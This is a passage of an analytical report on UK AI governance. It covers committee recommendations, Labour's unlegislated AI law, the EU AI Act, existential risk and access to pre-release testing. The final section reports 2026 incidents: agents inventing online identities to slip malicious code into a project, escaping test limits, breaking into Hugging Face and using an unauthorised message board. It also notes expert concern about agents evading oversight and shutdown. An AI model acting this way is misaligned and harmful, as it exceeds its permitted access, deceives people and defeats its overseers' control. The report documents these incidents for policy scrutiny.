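The committee asked for more public money and suggested that the government consider a one-off or regular levy on industry. The Financial Conduct Authority is already funded entirely by fees from the firms it regulates, and Ofcom charges broadcasters and telecoms companies. But Dawes had told the members that Ofcom's difficulty was a Treasury cap on its budget, which had stayed flat in cash terms for years. A levy would not help a regulator in that position unless the Treasury also let it spend the proceeds. The committee did not say whether the companies that develop AI or the much larger number that use it should pay.

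According to Whittaker's summary, Labour did not adopt the levy in its January 2025 reply. Ministers promised funding to strengthen regulators' AI skills and said existing regulators were in most cases best placed to apply the rules. They also pointed to the new Regulatory Innovation Office, created to help regulators speed up approvals and update their rules.

### Labour's promised law

Labour won the July 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The law the committee had requested would have placed the due regard duty on regulators, whereas Labour's rules would apply directly to developers. In the King's Speech that month, the government said it intended to legislate, but its list of bills did not include one on AI.

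Ministers repeated the promise for some months. On 10 January 2025, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, by then chaired by Chi Onwurah, published the government's reply to the final report. The reply committed ministers to consult on a law and to give the AI Safety Institute a legal basis. Whittaker expected the consultation that spring. Five days after the reply was published, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) told Parliament in a written answer that it still intended to keep the manifesto commitment. In a statement of 3 February, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), ministers described the planned law as "highly targeted".

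Four people held the post of science secretary in less than three and a half years before Andy Burnham abolished it in July 2026, and none introduced the promised bill. Responsibility passed to the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds. AI kept its place in cabinet because Burnham gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. But in October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go. A few days later, Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, "We will legislate wherever necessary." This is close to the conditional position Clark's committee took in 2024, and it too lacks criteria for deciding when a law is necessary.

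The government did make one move towards a law that month. It proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Ministers would have broad discretion to inspect the companies and test their systems.

In November 2026 a different committee made a much larger case for legislation. This was the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which examines the merged department and has a Labour chair, Liam Byrne. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), found that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance", where frontier AI means the most advanced models. The committee identified ten gaps, including the lack of powers to access models, require companies to report incidents or halt a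 release. It also wanted developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm. Ministers again faced a demand for a law from a committee on which their own party had a majority, with seven of the eleven members.

Reynolds rejected the idea of a frontier AI law on 6 December. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that Reynolds also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. He worried that Britain might legislate and find it had "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. In 2023 Donelan had argued that it was too soon to legislate, whereas Reynolds argued that Britain could not do it alone, which more time would not change.

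Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Whether companies would accept those terms or withdraw depends on how much their British customers are worth to them and how much the rules would cost. The threat to the testing institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, is easier to believe. Constantin reported that officials feared the institute could lose early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. Developers grant that access voluntarily, so they could end it without giving up any sales.

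Reynolds's position is hard to reconcile with the October clause. Ministers could consistently support a power to test a company's systems while opposing a duty to test every model before release. But a developer willing to leave Britain over compulsory testing might also object to a minister who could order an inspection at any time.

The committee was right in 2023 that a new law was unlikely before late 2025 and, if anything, was too hopeful. By December 2026, more than three and a half years after the white paper, Parliament had enacted neither the due regard duty nor Labour's rules for developers. It had legislated on particular harms, such as sexual deepfakes, but those laws do not serve the purpose of either proposal.

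### The European standard

The committee's other forecast, that EU rules might become the default, is harder to judge. The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. It bans a few uses, such as emotion recognition in most workplaces and schools, and leaves the great majority alone. High-risk uses, including recruitment tools, must meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Developers of general-purpose models have separate obligations, which are stricter for the most powerful models. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

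In May 2024 the committee expected the bans to apply by the end of that year, the rules on general-purpose models from June 2025 and the whole Act from about June 2026. The bans applied from February 2025 and the rules on general-purpose models from August 2025, both slightly later than expected. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

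The proposed delay gives some support to the Act's early critics. Hugh Milward of Microsoft UK had told the committee that the EU's approach was "a model of how not to do it", and Katherine Holden of the trade body techUK had objected to its fixed list of high-risk uses. Both represented companies that would have to comply, but the French president, Emmanuel Macron, had also warned that Europe might regulate things it no longer produced.

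The Act applies to British companies because it covers any AI system sold in the EU or whose use affects people there. A British exporter would have had to follow it even if Parliament had passed the committee's bill in 2023. By December 2026, however, the Act had not become the model for British policy. The committee had expected foreign rules to limit Britain's choices, but British ministers were more worried about foreign companies. When Reynolds explained why Britain should not legislate alone, he cited competition between the United States and China and the risk of losing the newest models.

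## Existential risk and the testing of advanced models

The last of the twelve challenges is existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently ends its control over its own future. In its 2023 report, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee did not take a position on how real the danger was. It noted that some people saw AI as a grave threat to human life, and said that "if that is a possibility, governance needs to provide protections for national security".

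That wording narrows the problem halfway through. Security services deal with enemies, such as a terrorist who wants help with a weapon. But AI could also endanger people when no enemy is involved, if a respectable company's system stopped obeying the people in charge of it. The committee received evidence about both dangers but did not separate them.

### The evidence of 2023

Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, and Richard Moulange, a Cambridge researcher, wrote to the committee about international security. They suggested that AI could help people develop new biological or chemical weapons, cause a conflict to escalate by accident, or undermine nuclear deterrence. Deterrence works because each side expects the other to survive a first strike and hit back, so a system that made hidden missiles easier to find could weaken it.

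Matt Clifford, then an adviser to the government on AI, had told an interviewer that within two years models could pose threats that "could kill many humans, not all humans". That would be catastrophic but not existential. Ian Hogarth, an investor, went further in April 2023, when he warned of a "God-like AI" that might make the human race obsolete or destroy it, though he thought its arrival hard to predict. Two months later ministers put him in charge of the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute.

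Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, told the members that such predictions could come true. He thought the international rules on nuclear weapons offered a template for dealing with the danger. His fellow researcher Michael Cohen explained why rival countries might accept such rules. He asked the members to imagine a button on Mars, labelled "geopolitical dominance", that would kill everyone if anyone pressed it. If every government understood this, he said, none would race to Mars.

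Cohen's argument holds only if governments are nearly certain about what the button would do. A government that expected a 90% chance of dominance and a 10% chance of disaster might still go ahead, especially if it thought a rival was about to. Experts in 2023 disagreed about AI, so governments were unlikely to agree. The committee also noted that an inspection system like the nuclear one would be a serious diplomatic and technical challenge. Nuclear inspectors can look for large plants and weigh uranium, but a trained model is a file that people can copy.

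On the other side, the committee quoted Joelle Pineau, then head of AI research at Meta, and Will Douglas Heaven, an editor at MIT Technology Review. Pineau complained that talk of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, "takes the oxygen out of the room" for any other discussion. That could be true even if the danger is real. Heaven suggested that if something sounds like bad science fiction, "maybe it is", which is a reason for suspicion but does not show that the danger is unreal. The committee took both remarks from the magazine's newsletters and did not question either person, so it never heard the sceptics' case properly.

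Elsewhere in the report, the members nearly ruled out a loss of control. They wrote that AI does not create "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions", because humans instruct a model and then use what it produces. If that held for all future systems, Hogarth's scenario could not happen and misuse would be the only remaining risk. Osborne had told them that current AI was very far from human-level intelligence, but he had also called predicting the future "a mug's game" and said the technology had repeatedly exceeded expectations.

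The members also doubted that anyone could deliver the pause some observers wanted in developing certain kinds of AI. They added that leading companies sometimes welcome regulation because it keeps newcomers out. Neither point is relevant to whether a pause would be a good idea if countries could agree on one.

### Clark and the Bletchley summit

Rishi Sunak's government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States and China were among the 28 countries that signed its declaration, along with the European Union. They also agreed to commission a scientific report on advanced AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would chair.

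As the summit closed, Clark called it a success in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Bletchley Park AI summit SITC Chair comment* (2023) and said the declaration "correctly identifies potential risks". But he described existential risk as "just one of the 12 governance challenges" and wanted ministers to deal first with harms that were already happening. He mentioned bias, faked speech and the exposure of personal data, as well as the question of open-source models.

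Clark was arguing about which work should come first, not dismissing the danger. Counting challenges is a poor way to decide that, since one of the twelve could matter more than the other eleven combined. The government's record gave him a better argument, because ministers had organised a world summit in five months but had not yet answered the white paper consultation, which closed in June.

Six days later Clark questioned Clifford, who had been the prime minister's representative at the summit. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee transcript, Clark began by asking him to define safety. Clifford said it involved two questions. The first was what powerful systems can do and who can use them, and the second was whether they do what the user intends. Clark then asked whether unacceptable bias was a safety risk, and Clifford agreed that it was.

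Clifford rejected the division between short-term and long-term risks. He said that OpenAI's GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train and that developers would spend 10 to 100 times as much on the models due in 2024. Nobody, including the developers, could predict what those models would be able to do. On that view, the dangers Clark wanted to give lower priority might be only a year away.

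Clark had expected to question Donelan that day. They exchanged letters on AI governance, dated 10 and 24 November, and she appeared on 13 December. At that hearing he used his comparison with Covid to press for a review of regulators' powers. He did not take the reasoning further, but if governments should prepare for threats whose source they cannot predict, they also have a reason to work on existential risk before anyone can show that it is close.

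### The division of labour proposed in 2024

In its final report, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee endorsed the white paper's description of existential risk as "high impact but low probability". It said that regulators should concentrate on present harms, and that the national security services, with support from the AI Safety Institute, should assess existential risk and respond to it. If the risk seemed to have grown more acute, the committee added, governments should discuss what to do at international meetings such as the AI summits.

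The committee said the low estimate "appears to be accurate" but gave no evidence for it. It had just quoted the scientific report that came out of the Bletchley summit, in which the experts found "no consensus" on how likely the worst outcomes were. This suggests that nobody knew the probability. The same experts had described AI agents that might gather resources, interfere with oversight and avoid being switched off, because doing so would help with almost any goal. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to that work, wanted a treaty requiring developers to build in an off-switch.

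A House of Lords committee was slightly more precise that year. According to a peer in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI*, it had found a "non-zero likelihood" of existential risks materialising, though not within three years. That is still vague, but a later committee could use the three-year period to decide when to reassess the risk.

Existential risk from AI could deserve priority even if its probability is low. The UK has nearly 70 million people, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all of them has an expected toll of about 70,000 deaths. Critics usually reply that nobody can tell one in a thousand from one in a million here, and that with stakes this large an invented number could justify any amount of spending. This is a fair objection to relying on the calculation, but it does not justify assuming the smaller number, and a government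 can still ask which precautions are cheap and useful.

There is a good case for the way the committee divided the work. The medicines regulator can judge a program that reads scans, but it cannot find out whether a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen. Clifford had told the members that even the AI companies could not test for the most extreme biological and cyber threats, because governments keep the necessary knowledge secret. Regulators were also short of money and specialists. If responsibility for existential risk had been split among the 14 regulators that ministers had asked for AI plans, probably none would have done much about it.

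The arrangement provided little means of acting on a growing risk. Security services work in secret, which makes it hard for Parliament to check their work, and the Institute had no power over developers. The members also didn't say how growing risk would be measured or who would judge it. Their chapter on legislation had suggested criteria for a law, such as a model's performance, but here the only consequence of a greater danger would be a discussion.

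### Access to unreleased models

The Institute could do its work only if it had access to new models before their public release. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, ministers promised that it would test new systems to find out what each could do. It would not certify a model as safe or decide whether a company could release it.

Its access came from an agreement at Bletchley, where nine developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, said they would work with governments to test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. Clifford told the committee that companies should not do this alone because each month of testing now delayed a product in a crowded market, whereas OpenAI had no serious competitor when it spent six months testing GPT-4. Emran Mian, a senior official, said he did not want companies "marking their own homework".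 Chinese companies were not part of the agreement. Clifford attributed this to their different customers and to China's lack of security cooperation with the West.

By the following spring the agreement was in doubt. Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had let the Institute test a model before release, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had not. Donelan would not tell the Commons which models the Institute was testing. In May the Institute published results for five models, all already available to the public.

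The committee said that the reports, "if true", would undermine the Institute's mission. It asked the government to list the models tested before release, summarise the findings, and say whether developers had made any changes or refused to. It also asked ministers to name any company that had denied access and give its reasons. This was one of the committee's most practical proposals, because publicity is almost the only penalty for breaking a promise under a voluntary agreement.

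According to Whittaker, the Labour government replied in January 2025 that many of the details were commercially sensitive and that it could not publish them. Wiggin noted that officials were still working on access agreements with developers, 14 months after Bletchley. Some politicians then criticized Google DeepMind by name, the company that Politico had singled out for cooperating. MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* reports that they complained about a lack of transparency in the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro that March.

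Ministers held the same position for another year. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the Institute the kind of early access that Google DeepMind gave for Gemini 3. In the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities. He gave a similar answer in March about xAI's Grok model.

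The government was less constrained by these sensitivities when it had good news to report. In June a minister told the Lords that the Institute had seen Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In July Narayan told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all gave early access to their recent core models (eWEEK, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). This was a large improvement on 2024. Narayan did not list Meta or xAI, but he did not say that either had refused, so the committee's question about them remained open.

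The testing seems to have been useful. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credited the Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, and Narayan said that developers had fixed a large number of them. But Parliament could not verify much of this without a list of models and findings. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) also complained that the Institute had taken almost two months to confirm a meeting.

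The committee had worried about companies that would not cooperate, but in June 2026 the American government's export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models temporarily. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* used the episode to show how quickly Britain could lose access. A British law on testing could put pressure on Anthropic, but it could not override American export controls.

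### The incidents of 2026

Clifford had told the committee that governments should test a model in whatever form the public would get it. By 2026 that increasingly meant agents, systems that carry out long tasks with software tools and often an internet connection. In late July the Institute ran 122 cybersecurity tests on such agents and recorded 19 unauthorised actions in ten of them. In the worst case, eWEEK reported, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented online identities to win over its maintainer. The attempt failed, and the Institute found no resulting harm.

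That same month several OpenAI agents, which had communicated through an unauthorised message board, escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to eWEEK, they were looking for solutions to the test and used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. In August Meta reported that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service after a mistake in setting up a test gave it internet access.

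These cases are hard to reconcile with the committee's 2023 statement that AI does not make independent decisions. People set the tasks, and in the Institute's tests they had also turned off some safeguards and allowed internet access. But nobody told the agents to invent identities or attack another company. The committee's description fitted the chatbots of its time, but the committee wrongly presented it as a fact about AI in general. The incidents are irrelevant to its separate claim that AI is not sentient.

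It is less clear whether existential risk had grown. None of the incidents came close to threatening humanity, and faulty test arrangements contributed to several of them. But they do show that agents can get past limits set by specialists, which is one step in most accounts of how people might lose control. In September, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the minister's view that the risks had increased. The committee advised in 2024 that a judgement of that kind about existential risk should lead to international talks, but it gave no advice on what Britain should do at home.

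In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, Clark's successor as chair, asked what companies had to report after such an incident and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Reporting rules would have limits, because a company can report only what it has noticed. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, the break-in at Hugging Face appeared to have happened several days before OpenAI knew of it.

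Ministers announced their plans in October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). They would consider how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, would work with the Institute on how to respond to incidents involving agents, much as the committee had proposed. Ministers also wanted the cybersecurity rules for essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, to cover loss of control. That would make loss of control part of regulators' everyday work, though the committee had told them to concentrate on immediate concerns.
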